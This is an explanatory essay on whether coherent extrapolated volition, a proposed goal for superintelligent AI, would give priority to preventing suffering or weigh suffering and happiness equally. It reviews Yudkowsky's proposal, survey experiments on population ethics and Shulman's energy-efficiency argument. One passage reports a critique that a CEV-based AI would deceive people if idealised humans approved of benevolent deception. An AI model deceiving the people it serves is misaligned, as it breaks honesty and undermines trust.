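# Would idealised human values give priority to preventing suffering, or weigh suffering and happiness equally?

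## What is being asked?

Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want if they were better informed, thought more clearly and were closer to who they wish to be. Some researchers would make it the goal of artificial intelligence far more capable than people. Such a machine would work out what humans would ask for after much more learning and reflection, and act on that instead of on what they ask for today. Its actions would therefore depend heavily on how reflection changes people's values. A major open question is whether people would then give priority to preventing suffering or weigh suffering and happiness equally.

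The best-known version of the idea is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) while at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Fred wants the box with the diamond in it, in the sense of wanting that Yudkowsky calls volition.

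CEV extends this thought from Fred's boxes to everything that humanity wants. Yudkowsky asks what we would wish for under four idealising conditions:

- We knew more. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would ask for box B.
- We thought faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to cover thinking better. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.
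- We were more the people we wished we were. Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred in him would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
- We had grown up farther together. The extrapolation has to follow people who go on talking and arguing with one another, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

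The word "coherent" adds a further requirement, that the AI act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Yudkowsky gives an example in a later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. If nearly everyone, on reflection, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but there would be no agreement at all about the best pizza topping, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of topping alone. He also sets stricter conditions than he did in 2004. The idealised humans now know everything the AI knows, understand themselves perfectly, and can consider all the arguments, including every argument that anyone could make about suffering.

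Giving an AI a list of good values would preserve the mistakes of whoever wrote it. In Yudkowsky's example, ancient Greeks would have told the machine to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. A list would also leave out whatever its writers forgot, which Yudkowsky expects to be most of what people care about.

The proposal is more than twenty years old and still debated. In *Position*, a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kazeev and Phan (2026) accept replacing the preferences that people's behaviour reveals with some idealised target. But they object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that the only test of a right answer is still what humanity would want. If idealised humans approved of some benevolent deception, an AI built on CEV would deceive. Kazeev and Phan would rather make honesty, accuracy, competence and lawfulness minimum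 requirements that even idealised human wishes cannot override.

Their objection also applies to suffering, as Yudkowsky had already conceded. He imagines a majority with little concern for fairness voting to let anyone do anything they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. He considers this a real possibility but refuses to add a rule against it, because he thinks programmers who fix the answers in advance have taken over the world. The most he allows is a "Last Judge" with an off switch.

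So it would be useful to know roughly what people would say on reflection. Anyone deciding whether CEV is a good target has reason to care where it leads, especially if it might lead to suffering on an enormous scale. Yudkowsky discouraged guesses about CEV's results because he thought they distracted people from the technical work. He banned them from the SL4 mailing list, except for members who donated to his institute, at a rate of $10 for 48 hours of argument. That may have been a fair judgement about priorities in 2004.

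### Four claims under one name

People who call suffering and happiness asymmetric may mean any of four claims, and an argument for one often doesn't support another.

1. Suffering has a higher exchange rate. The exchange rate is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. On a symmetric view the number is one. Here it is higher: perhaps two, perhaps a thousand.
2. Some suffering has lexical priority. No quantity of happiness can make up for it. The term comes from the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.
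3. Creating happy lives adds no value. Happiness may matter a great deal to people who exist, but a world is no better for having additional happy people in it.
4. The worst pains are in fact more intense than the best pleasures.

The claims about exchange rates, lexical priority and new lives are about value. The claim about intensity is a factual claim about what brains can produce, so someone could accept it and still hold that happiness and suffering count equally, unit for unit.

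In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Simon Knutsson and Vinding use the term for any view that gives "a foremost priority to the reduction of suffering", though they grant that the category has no sharp boundary. They also make a lexical claim, that preventing severe suffering is always more important than creating anything good. When discussing new lives, they ask the reader to picture empty space, where they see no waste and no potential that anyone ought to fill. They also find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. This claim is much broader than the one about new lives because it also covers the happiness of people who already exist, and they add that a suffering-focused view does not require it.

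It is easy to confuse what someone believes about the intensity of suffering with how much weight they give it. Suppose that a woman turns down an hour of the best possible pleasure because it would come with one minute of torture. She may believe that the torture is more than sixty times as intense as the pleasure, in which case she can weigh suffering and happiness equally and still refuse. Or she may believe that it is only ten times as intense, but give each unit of suffering more than six times the weight of a unit of happiness. An observer couldn't tell these refusals apart, but extrapolation could treat them differently. Knowing more will correct her if she is wrong about the intensity, but giving suffering more weight involves no factual mistake, so that weighting might remain even if she knew every fact.

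### The views as formulas

Let H be the total happiness in a population and S the total suffering, measured by intensity and duration on a common scale. It is far from obvious that such a scale exists, but the formulas need one. The symmetric view gives the value V of the population as

V = H − S

and the view with a higher exchange rate gives it as

V = H − kS, with k greater than 1.

A lexical threshold, an intensity of suffering above which no happiness can compensate, does not fit this pattern. Whatever finite number one picks for k, enough happiness will turn the total positive. The view needs a ranking in two parts. Let E be the total suffering that lies above the threshold. To compare two outcomes:

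1. The outcome with the smaller E is better.
2. If E is the same in both, the outcome with the larger H − S is better.

*Negative utilitarianism*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as a hybrid between strong lexical and weak negative utilitarianism. Below the threshold, ordinary trade-offs go on as before. (The entry describes the threshold as an amount of suffering. An intensity is one way to fill that in, and a total over a lifetime would be another.)

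In a hypothetical population of ten people, eight have happy lives worth 10 units each, one has a life of mild misery that adds up to 20 units of suffering, and one undergoes torture amounting to 30 units of suffering, all above the threshold. So H is 80, S is 50 and E is 30. Is it better for this population to exist than for nobody to exist? An empty world has no happiness or suffering, so it scores zero throughout. The table gives the answer for this population and for two variations, one with four more happy lives and one without the torture victim.

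| View | The ten people | With four more happy people | Without the victim of torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric: H − S | +30, better than nothing | +70, better | +60, better |
| Weighted: H − 2S | −20, worse than nothing | +20, better | +40, better |
| Lexical threshold | Worse than nothing | Worse | Better |

The weighted verdict on the original ten changes sign at k = 1.6 (80 divided by 50), so a fairly small disagreement about k is enough to make one person welcome this population and another regret it. On the weighted view, extra happy people can always outweigh the suffering, and in this case three are enough. On the threshold view, even a billion would not outweigh the torture, but without the torture that view gives the same answer as the symmetric one.

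The claim about new lives instead determines whose happiness counts towards H. If the ten people are a population that somebody might create, the eight happy lives add nothing to H, so even with k at 1 the total is 0 − 50 = −50. If the ten already exist, their happiness counts and the total is +30. Someone can therefore weigh happiness and suffering equally and still think it would be wrong to create these ten people.

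The claim about intensity changes only the numbers that go into the formulas. If the true figure for the torture is 90 units rather than the estimated 30, S rises to 110 and the symmetric total falls from +30 to −30. A believer in symmetry who learned this would now judge the population bad on balance, though her values had not changed.

### Where extrapolation might end

People who reflect might all come to accept symmetry. They would then set k at 1, give up any threshold, and count a new happy life as a gain. An AI that followed their values would weigh suffering and happiness equally when trading one off against the other.

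They might instead agree that suffering has priority, but they could still disagree about how strong that priority is. Someone who sets k at 2 and someone who believes in a threshold both reject the ten-person population above. If three more happy people were added, the first would welcome the population and the second would still reject it. The two would also disagree about whether to bring about a future with vast numbers of happy lives and a little torture.

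The disagreement might also last. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, a paper led from Google DeepMind, Joel Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think that lasting disagreement is normal in societies. They object that CEV treats moral disputes as products of misunderstanding, lack of time to think, or impulses that our better selves would disown. In their view, people can differ over basic values in ways that no argument removes, and societies hold together through their means of settling conflicts. The objection is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky, who says it seems unlikely that all humans carry the same implicit moral questions and expects some extrapolated volitions to conflict. Neither side has observed anyone undergo the kind of reflection at issue, and general remarks about society cannot settle whether people would go on disagreeing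 about suffering.

The remaining possibility is that the same person could reach different values depending on how the extrapolation is done. She might end up with k = 1 by one route and with a lexical threshold by another, depending on which arguments she heard first, or on whether "knowing more" means reading about torture or remembering it. Each route might count as knowing more and thinking better. Yudkowsky wrote that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable endpoints, or might all lead to the same one, and that he could live with several endpoints so long as each was a nice place to live. That condition doesn't help much in a dispute about suffering, because the parties disagree partly about which places are nice.

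He also considered extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred, which might lead to more priority for preventing suffering. He preferred not to build in this restriction, because if people judge compassion to be better than hatred, that judgement is already part of what they wish to be, and the extrapolation should reflect it.

### Idealised values and moral truth

The discussion so far concerns what people would value if idealised, not what is right, though some philosophers think these are the same question. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith uses the name "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. On this view, if your idealised self would set k at 3, you should too. Something like this view had been Carlsmith's best guess, but he came to doubt that it can provide an authoritative standard,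 partly because it risks being circular and partly because there may be no single idealised version of you.

The rival view is that there is a "normative reality", as Carlsmith calls it in *Subjectivism and moral authority*, that does not depend on what anyone cares about. He illustrates the issue with an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the AI had more knowledge and more time to think, it would not obviously stop wanting paperclips. People who believe in an objective morality will say that it has missed something, but they have to allow that idealised humans could miss something too, even if they all agreed.

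In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. In the later account he defends the theory that a person who asks what is right is asking, so far as the question means anything, what an idealised version of that person would want. The two positions fit together well enough, though they can look inconsistent. The earlier remark is about the pooled wishes of humanity, while the theory is about each speaker's own.

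The distinction affects what the evidence can show. Someone who believes in an objective morality may think that the correct value of k is 1 and still expect humans to settle on 5 after reflection, or the other way round. For her, facts about human psychology help predict what an AI built on CEV would do, but don't settle whether it would be acting well. For an idealising subjectivist, the same facts bear directly on what is right for each person. If people's idealised values differ, then on that theory no single value of k is correct for everyone.

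## How do people weigh suffering against happiness today?

Any extrapolation of human values has to start from the values people have now. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (*Population ethical intuitions*, 2022) measured some of these in nine online experiments with American participants. (The abstract gives a total of 5,776 people, but the nine recruitment figures add up to 4,776.) Participants disagreed a lot, but on average they gave suffering more weight than happiness when judging a whole population, and gave the two equal weight when judging the addition of one new person.

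### How many happy people does it take?

In the first experiment, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants. About half of these participants read that some inhabitants are always extremely happy, with a feeling like falling in love, and that the rest are always extremely unhappy, with a feeling like being tortured. On average, they said 75.6% of the inhabitants would have to be happy for this world to be better than no world at all, or about three happy people for every unhappy one. The other participants read that everyone is happy part of the time and unhappy the rest, and said on average that people would have to be happy 75.0% of the time.

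This doesn't show that people's exchange rate is three, since torture is probably much more intense than falling in love. The answers are still evidence about lexical priority. Anyone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for torture should have answered 100%. With an average of 75.6% and a standard deviation of 17 points, at most a third of the group can have done so.

The second experiment, with 356 people, introduced a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. Scores of −1 and +1 meant very mild feelings. Each participant saw one of four combinations of mild and extreme feelings. The table's two right-hand columns are simple arithmetic, with "extreme" counted as 100 and "mild" as 1. The last column gives the exchange rate k at which the average answer would be the break-even point.

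| The happy people | The unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Share a symmetric view requires | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | just over 50% | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | just over 99% | 0.05 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | about 1% | 160 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | just over 50% | 1.8 |

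Exchange rates of 0.05 and 160 can't both describe the same person's moral view. The answers shifted in the right direction as the intensities changed, but by far less than they would have if participants had been multiplying intensity by the number of people. Participants may have rejected the idea that +100 is a hundred times as good as +1. A simpler explanation is that they may have started with what seemed a decent majority and adjusted it a bit. Either way, it would be unwise to infer an exact exchange rate from any one of these questions.

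The third experiment gives the best evidence that people weight suffering more heavily, because it held intensity equal. The researchers told 278 people that the good and bad experiences were both mild and equally intense, and that an hour of each would be neutral overall for a typical person. They excluded the four who rejected these assumptions. Participants still wanted 61.8% of people to be happy, or each person to be happy 60.4% of the time, which is a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The results were the same when the analysis kept only the 83% who said afterwards that they had assumed equal intensity.

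However, the most common answer was 51%, the smallest whole-number majority, and 37% of participants thought that 50% or 51% was enough, which means they weighed suffering and happiness equally or almost equally. The experiment also dealt only with mild feelings, for which the researchers thought equal intensity would be easier to imagine, so it doesn't show whether people would give extra weight to torture if they believed that an equally intense pleasure existed.

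### Adding one more person

The procreation asymmetry is the claim that we have moral reason not to create miserable lives, but no moral reason to create happy ones just because they would be happy. Many philosophers find at least the second half intuitive, but participants in a study by Caviola and colleagues did not. The 157 participants pictured a million people whose lives are exactly neutral, and then one more person at +100 (happy) or −100 (unhappy). They rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 as no change. Adding the happy person averaged 5.06 and adding the unhappy person averaged 3.08, which are almost the same distance from 4.

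The researchers repeated this with 369 people, some of whom started from an empty world and others from ten billion neutral people. Those who started from the empty world gave ratings of 5.64 for a happy person and 2.38 for an unhappy one, again nearly symmetric. A commenter on the forum post *The psychology of population ethics* worried that respondents might be thinking about a new person's effects on parents and society. The empty world partly addresses this, since it contains nobody else to affect. Another worry is that a seven-point scale is crude, so participants may choose "better" and "much better" for happy people and "worse" and "much worse" for unhappy people without meaning that the sizes match.

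Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, in which participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought it would be morally relevant if the child's life would be full of happiness, and also if it would be full of suffering. Only 15% held the strict asymmetry, the view that suffering matters to the decision but happiness doesn't.

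These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that people required about 60% of a whole population to be happy. Suppose a world is built one person at a time, with 55 happy people and 45 equally unhappy ones. If each happy person adds as much value as each unhappy person removes, the world ends up better than nothing. Yet the average participant in the equal-intensity experiment would call it worse than nothing. Caviola and colleagues see no inconsistency here, and suggest that people judge the final state of a population differently from a change to it. But the judgements are inconsistent if a population's value is the sum of what its members add. Different people took part in the different experiments, so it isn't clear how many individuals hold both views.

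People also stop treating happiness and suffering symmetrically when populations are large. When 789 people compared civilisations that differed only in size, they preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. They always preferred the smaller of two unhappy civilisations, and this preference strengthened as the numbers grew. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out.

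David Reinstein summarised two reviews of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research. He thinks the paper is a strong start but needs follow-up work before anyone can be reasonably confident about the general population's intuitions. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, has only weak confidence in the symmetry result because he expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between.

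### When the suffering is extreme

People give much higher exchange rates when asked about causing or undergoing extreme pain. In a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues also describe, 14 participants were asked to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused to press it. When asked for the smallest number of minutes of pleasure that would change their minds, nobody gave a number below 800. In a second version, the pleasure went to ten people for a minute each, and all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough.

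Caviola and colleagues found something similar in preliminary work. Participants required a higher share of happy people when asked what mix would make them willing to push a button that created the world. The average was about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, according to *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* by the Center for Reducing Suffering, which campaigns on the issue. Most people think causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit, so reluctance to press the button doesn't necessarily reflect a view about which world is better. The researchers add that the wording may explain part of the difference.

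That problem doesn't arise when people choose for themselves. In Reducing Suffering's *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare*, Brian Tomasik asked respondents whether they would burn in gasoline for one minute if they would then receive extra years of happy, youthful life. Almost half said they would refuse for any number of years. Some may have distrusted the hypothetical genie making the offer or assumed that their burns would last. Even those who took the offer as intended may have refused because of a belief about how bad burning feels, out of terror, or because they don't much want extra years.

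A survey of blog readers casts doubt on the idea that such questions reveal a settled view in each person. Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) reports readers' answers to several choices between suffering and death. Opinions differed enormously, and a person's answer to one question only weakly predicted their answer to the next.

### Newer surveys

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked a representative sample of 2,068 British adults how much more it matters to help people who are badly off. The survey measured life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, set the value of raising someone from 2 to 3 at 100, and asked how much each higher step was worth. The median answers fell steadily, from 83 for the step from 3 to 4 down to 49 for the step from 9 to 10.

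So the typical respondent thinks helping someone near the bottom is about twice as important as helping someone near the top. This priority for the worse off resembles a suffering-focused view, but a suffering-focused view needs a neutral point, below which life is bad. In a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, people said on average that they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3, but indifferent between living and dying at 1.3. If the neutral point is 1.3, none of Layard and Oparina's questions involved a life that was bad overall. If it is 5.3, steps below it are worth about one and a half times as much as steps above it, by their figures. That is close to the figure from the equal-intensity experiment, but this may be a coincidence, because the value of a step declines smoothly through the neutral point.

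The design also pushes answers in one direction, because the first step was fixed at 100, the top of the range, and respondents could not rate a higher step above it. A fifth of them said the questions made no sense to them at all. This group showed no extra concern for the worse off, so the overall figure understates the concern among respondents who understood the task.

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), Crispin Cooper and colleagues got much stronger results by offering gambles to 300 British adults. One question asked respondents to imagine being a policymaker whose population all score 2 for life satisfaction. A policy would raise 99 in every 100 people to a score of 4 but kill the other, and nobody could know beforehand who would die. Layard and Oparina report that in the gambles without deaths, the median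 answer on society's behalf counted a loss as four times as important as an equal gain. They also put the two surveys on one scale, where a rise from 2 to 4 is worth 100. On that scale, a rise from 8 to 10 was worth between 2 and 13 in Cooper's data and over 50 in their own.

Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, asked 115 British adults to divide a health budget between two groups and, in some rounds, to decide whether the second group would exist. Nearly all gave up some total health to help the worse off. More than half would bring new people into existence only if their health would reach some minimum level. Neither the symmetric view nor the procreation asymmetry includes this condition. But health ranged from 0 to 100, and no level counted as worse than not existing, so the experiment couldn't test how people weigh suffering against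 happiness.

### What people value and what they expect

Someone might be pessimistic about humanity's future because she gives suffering great weight, or because she expects a lot of it. David Althaus, one of Caviola's co-authors, distinguishes these reasons using two ratios. A person's normative ratio is her exchange rate k, extended to include other goods and bads. Her expected ratio is the number of units of good she thinks the future will contain for each unit of bad. She should think the future worth having if her expected ratio is higher than her normative ratio.

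Suppose Anna and Ben both have a normative ratio of 10. Anna expects the future to contain 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, so she values it at 100 − 10 = +90 per unit of suffering. Ben expects only 5 units of happiness, so he values it at 5 − 10 = −5. They disagree about whether the future is worth having, but they share the same values, so better information should reduce their disagreement. Clara expects the same 5 to 1 ratio as Ben, but her normative ratio is 2, so she values the future at 5 − 2 = +3. She and Ben disagree about values, so no forecast will settle their disagreement.

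Most of the experiments above fix the proportions of happiness and suffering, so they measure the normative ratio. Althaus warns that one person may have several such ratios. The same person might accept a week of depression in exchange for one hour of a flourishing life, but want many years of flourishing life in exchange for a minute of torture. He proposed giving people about thirty such dilemmas and checking whether those with high ratios on some also have high ratios on the rest. The Slate Star Codex results suggest that the correlation would be weak.

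### Is the extra weight a bias?

Bad events affect people more than good ones, a finding psychologists call negativity bias. For example, losing money affects people more than gaining the same amount (loss aversion), and people still judge someone who has done two very immoral things as immoral even after many more good deeds. Caviola and colleagues think a bias of this kind may explain their results. Natural selection could have produced it, since missing a danger is more likely to be fatal than missing an opportunity.

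There is less evidence that negativity bias affects moral judgement, and it is mixed. Caviola and colleagues cite an experiment by Tappin and Capraro in which participants wanted to do good as much as they wanted to avoid doing something bad. If a general negativity bias governed these judgements, adding a miserable person should also have seemed a bigger change than adding a happy one, but Caviola and colleagues did not find this in their own results on new lives.

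Even if we confirmed that people are biased towards avoiding suffering, we wouldn't know whether they would keep that bias on reflection. Someone who learned that evolution gave her a strong aversion to suffering might keep it, as people keep loving their children after learning that this love evolved.

### What a few minutes of thought can show

In two of their experiments, Caviola and colleagues told some participants to answer from the gut and others to "think long and hard" and not to trust their first reaction blindly. Participants compared a population with higher average happiness to one with higher total happiness, such as 1,000 people at +100 and 100,000 people at +70. On a scale where 4 means equally good, the gut answers averaged 3.5, in favour of the small population, and the reflective ones averaged 4.2, in favour of the large one.

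A preference for larger totals makes a vast happy future look better and a vast miserable one look worse, so it doesn't favour either side of the dispute over suffering. In the experiments on how many happy people it takes to make up for the unhappy, the researchers asked participants for a number but didn't prompt them to reflect, so the results provide no direct evidence about whether reflection raises or lowers k.

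The study shows how little a short prompt to think hard can change people's answers. Some participants compared a world of 1,000 people at −100 with a world that had the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90. The second world has a better average only because it adds 1,000 people in near-maximal agony. Participants answering intuitively leaned towards it, at 3.3 on a scale where anything below 4 favours the better average. Those told to think hard still leaned towards it, at 3.65. Yet when asked in general terms whether it is good for new unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the average, participants said it was bad.

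Idealised reflection would surely involve facing that contradiction and considering new facts and arguments. The prompt only asked participants to try harder, so the change in their answers suggests, at most, that first reactions aren't fixed.

These samples also don't come close to representing humanity, whose wishes CEV is supposed to combine. Caviola's participants were Americans who take online surveys for less than fifty cents, and the newer studies all come from Britain. In one of the reflection experiments, about a quarter of the recruits failed a question about what zero on the happiness scale meant, and most of those thought it meant extreme unhappiness. The researchers excluded them, but an extrapolation of humanity's values would have to include them and work out what they cared about.

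All these surveys also concern human lives, and people may apply different standards to other beings. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, participants judged it worse to kill a human than to torture one, but worse to torture an animal than to kill it.

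## Would people who knew the full range of experience still count suffering for more?

Few people know what torture feels like, and perhaps nobody has felt a pleasure equally intense. The fuller knowledge that extrapolation assumes could include what such experiences are like. People may give suffering extra weight only because the worst pains they know of are more intense than the best pleasures they know of. If so, they might weigh suffering and happiness equally once they knew the full range.

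Carl Shulman's blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) is the best-known version of this argument. In his view, evolution made the worst human pains stronger than the best human pleasures because one injury can reduce an animal's expected number of offspring far more than one success can increase it. Suppose an animal would otherwise have six more offspring. A fatal injury would prevent all six, while one act of mating might add half an offspring on average. If the strength of the animal's feelings were proportional to these effects, the injury would be twelve times as painful as the mating was pleasant.

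Engineered minds would not need feelings that served reproduction, so their designers could make pleasure as intense as the hardware allowed. Shulman sees no problem with the idea of pleasures so intense that a being could feel them together with great pains and find the combination satisfying. In the comments below his post, he predicts that a "fully informed self" who had felt both extremes would be less inclined to give suffering extra weight.

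Even critics grant much of the evolutionary story. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding considers the objection that a powerful man with a huge number of children gains more than he would lose by dying. He is unconvinced, because having so many children takes many separate successes, while a single death rules them all out.

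It is harder to tell whether Shulman's prediction is right. Someone could accept that pleasures as intense as torture are possible and still deny that feeling them would change how people weigh suffering, or that it should.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

Shulman wanted to know how good or bad it would be for a civilisation to spread through the galaxy. The sun puts out vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, so computers that turned such energy into feelings could produce far more pleasure or pain than all humans and animals. He calls hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy "hedonium", and hardware that produces as much pain as possible "dolorium". Let H be the units of pleasure that hedonium yields per joule, and D the units of pain that dolorium yields per joule. If a civilisation spends X joules on hedonium and Y joules on dolorium, the balance of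 pleasure over pain is

V = HX − DY

Shulman assumes by default that H = D. A feeling may matter more if its subject can reflect on it, remember it and act on it, but those abilities should require as much energy for pain as for pleasure. The balance is then H(X − Y), which is positive whenever more energy goes into pleasure (X) than into pain (Y). Shulman thinks even quite weak benevolence in a future civilisation could be enough to make the balance positive.

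Equal efficiency does not imply equal value. Suppose H and D are both 1, and a civilisation spends 60 joules on hedonium and 40 on dolorium. On a symmetric view, the result is 60 − 40 = +20. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, it is 60 − 80 = −20. Shulman recognises this, and describes utilitarians who give suffering extra weight as people who would trade hedonium against dolorium at a different rate. His prediction that they would change their minds therefore depends on his claim about the fully informed self as well as on equal efficiency.

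The assumption that H = D is also open to question. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who commented on the post, objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful mental states may be easier to produce than pleasant ones. Shulman replied that pain accompanies damage in animals because evolution linked them, and that designers of artificial minds needn't copy the link. Gwern answered that this depends on whether the minds are in touch with the outside world. A mind that feels satisfied only when things are really going well needs a well-ordered world, which takes energy to create and maintain. If Gwern is right, equal efficiency is most plausible for minds that feel blissful whatever is happening around them. Many people would hesitate to count such a mind's bliss as equal to their own.

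Knutsson (2017) accepts that engineered beings could feel more pleasure and more pain than humans can, but he distinguishes efficiency from intensity. The most efficient way to produce 100 units of pleasure might be to run 100 minds that each feel one unit. H could therefore equal D even if the worst possible pain were ten times as intense as the best possible pleasure. He adds that the calculation leaves out the resources needed to design the hardware, which might be fewer for pain.

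### What is an equal amount?

Knutsson's main complaint is that nobody has defined a unit of pleasure or pain. Until someone does, the question of whether pleasure and pain are equally efficient has no answer. He compares it to asking whether a joule yields more "fearons" (units of fear) or "pridons" (units of pride).

One could define equal amounts of suffering and happiness by behaviour. Mice will cross an electrified surface to get tastier food, so a researcher could raise the current until a mouse hesitates and count the shock and the food as equal at that point. Shulman relies partly on this kind of evidence when he cites agents' choices in support of symmetry. But this definition guarantees that a creature's exchange rate in its own life is 1, so it rules out that someone who turns down bliss to avoid torture does so because she gives suffering more weight. Knutsson also asks how the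 choices of existing creatures could show that H = D. By Shulman's own account, evolution has skewed what those creatures feel.

Felt intensity, or how strong an experience seems to the one having it, leaves open how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, but it is difficult to measure. One proposal is to count the smallest changes that a person can notice. On this proposal, a headache forty noticeable steps below neutral is as intense as a pleasure forty steps above it. Nobody knows whether each step is the same size, or how to apply the idea to a machine. Knutsson imagines hardware designed to go through as many noticeable steps of pain as possible. It might reach a huge total without seeming to suffer very severely, and he thinks some people would feel that this was cheating.

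The remaining option is to call a pleasure and a pain equal when a person is morally indifferent between having both and having neither. This is convenient for making decisions, but it gives everyone an exchange rate of 1 by definition. Suppose two people agree on every physical and psychological fact about a bliss machine and an agony machine that use the same power. The first weighs happiness and suffering equally, so she says that H = D. The second gives suffering three times the weight, so he says that D = 3H. They seem to disagree about engineering, but they disagree only about values. Shulman warns that some people build a moral weighting into their unit this way.

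The claim that better knowledge would lower people's exchange rates makes most sense if "equal" means equal in felt intensity. Comparing intensities this way requires pleasure and pain to share a scale. Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that they are opposite sides of a single dimension of experience. Klocksiem (2010) notes in *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness* that people who see them as separate sensations find it hard to explain why they are opposites. Even if Moen is right, the dimension may extend further in one direction than in the other. Temperature, for example, has a single dimension, but from room temperature it can fall by less than 300 degrees Celsius and rise by millions.

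Some philosophers think that no pleasure is better than contentment. Tranquilism is the view that an experience is bad to the extent that it contains a craving for change, and that pleasure is no better than the absence of such craving. If this is true, nobody could engineer a pleasure good enough to match the badness of torture. Vinding finds a view of this kind plausible and cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports many states of unusually intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is positive. His testimony is evidence that a person can experience intense bliss without becoming a symmetrist. But Thisdell is only one person, and Vinding doesn't compare his testimony with that of people who drew the opposite conclusion from such experiences.

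### How much of the range do people know?

In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) argue that human feelings vary in strength much more than ordinary rating scales suggest. On a scale from 0 to 10, the top score is only ten times the lowest score above zero. They propose that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that these extremes happen often enough to matter for policy.

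They tested this in 2019 with a pilot survey of 110 online workers and discarded 13 responses as likely bots or not serious. The survey asked people to recall their three most painful and three most pleasurable experiences and rate them on a slider from 0 to 10. It then asked how many times more painful the most painful experience was than the second most painful, and how many times more pleasurable the most pleasurable was than the second.

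| | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers counted | 91 | 95 |
| Median ratio of the most intense experience to the second | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Range of the middle half of answers | 1.2 to 5.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 |

If each step up the scale doubles the intensity, fewer than seven steps separate the mildest experience from one a hundred times as intense. The slider scores suggest much smaller differences. The median score was 9.6 for the worst pain and 8.0 for the second worst, a ratio of only 1.2. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people give their most extreme experiences similar scores because the scale doesn't go high enough. They also acknowledge that asking "how many times worse" may encourage people to exaggerate.

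The survey has other limits. The researchers left out six answers of 100 times or more, though including them would have strengthened their case. Of the 77 people whose answers about pain seemed clear, 12 had rated their second worst pain higher on the slider than their worst. The survey also compared pains only with other pains and pleasures only with other pleasures, so the two medians of 2.0 don't show that the worst pain and the best pleasure are equally intense.

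If the ratios are even roughly right, people are in a poor position to judge experiences beyond their own. Someone who has had her second worst pain but not yet her worst has felt only about half the intensity she will feel. This supports Shulman's claim that people judge extreme pleasure in ignorance. But as Vinding observes, most people are also far from having felt the worst suffering, so it isn't obvious whether better knowledge would lead them to give suffering more weight or less.

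Suppose a woman's worst pain so far was 50 units and her best pleasure 20, but both can reach 1,000. Her experience suggests that pain can be two and a half times as intense as pleasure. If she knew the full range, she would learn that they can be equally intense, which might lead her to weigh suffering and happiness more equally. But she would also learn that agony can be twenty times as bad as anything she has known, and this might horrify her so much that she cared about little except preventing it.

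### A box of pleasure and a box of pain

Shulman defended his argument again in 2017, when members of an online forum discussed the Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), a talk about risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. A participant called cousin_it said that creating one universe full of pleasure and another full of pain feels strongly negative, and took this as a sign that the bad outweighs the good. Shulman asked whether the imagined pains and pleasures were of similar magnitude, since people tend not to compare like with like. cousin_it replied that the comparison was of what the same resources could produce, and restated the example as a box of pleasure and a box of pain. cousin_it would strongly object to creating both boxes, and asked whether Shulman thought extrapolation would remove this preference.

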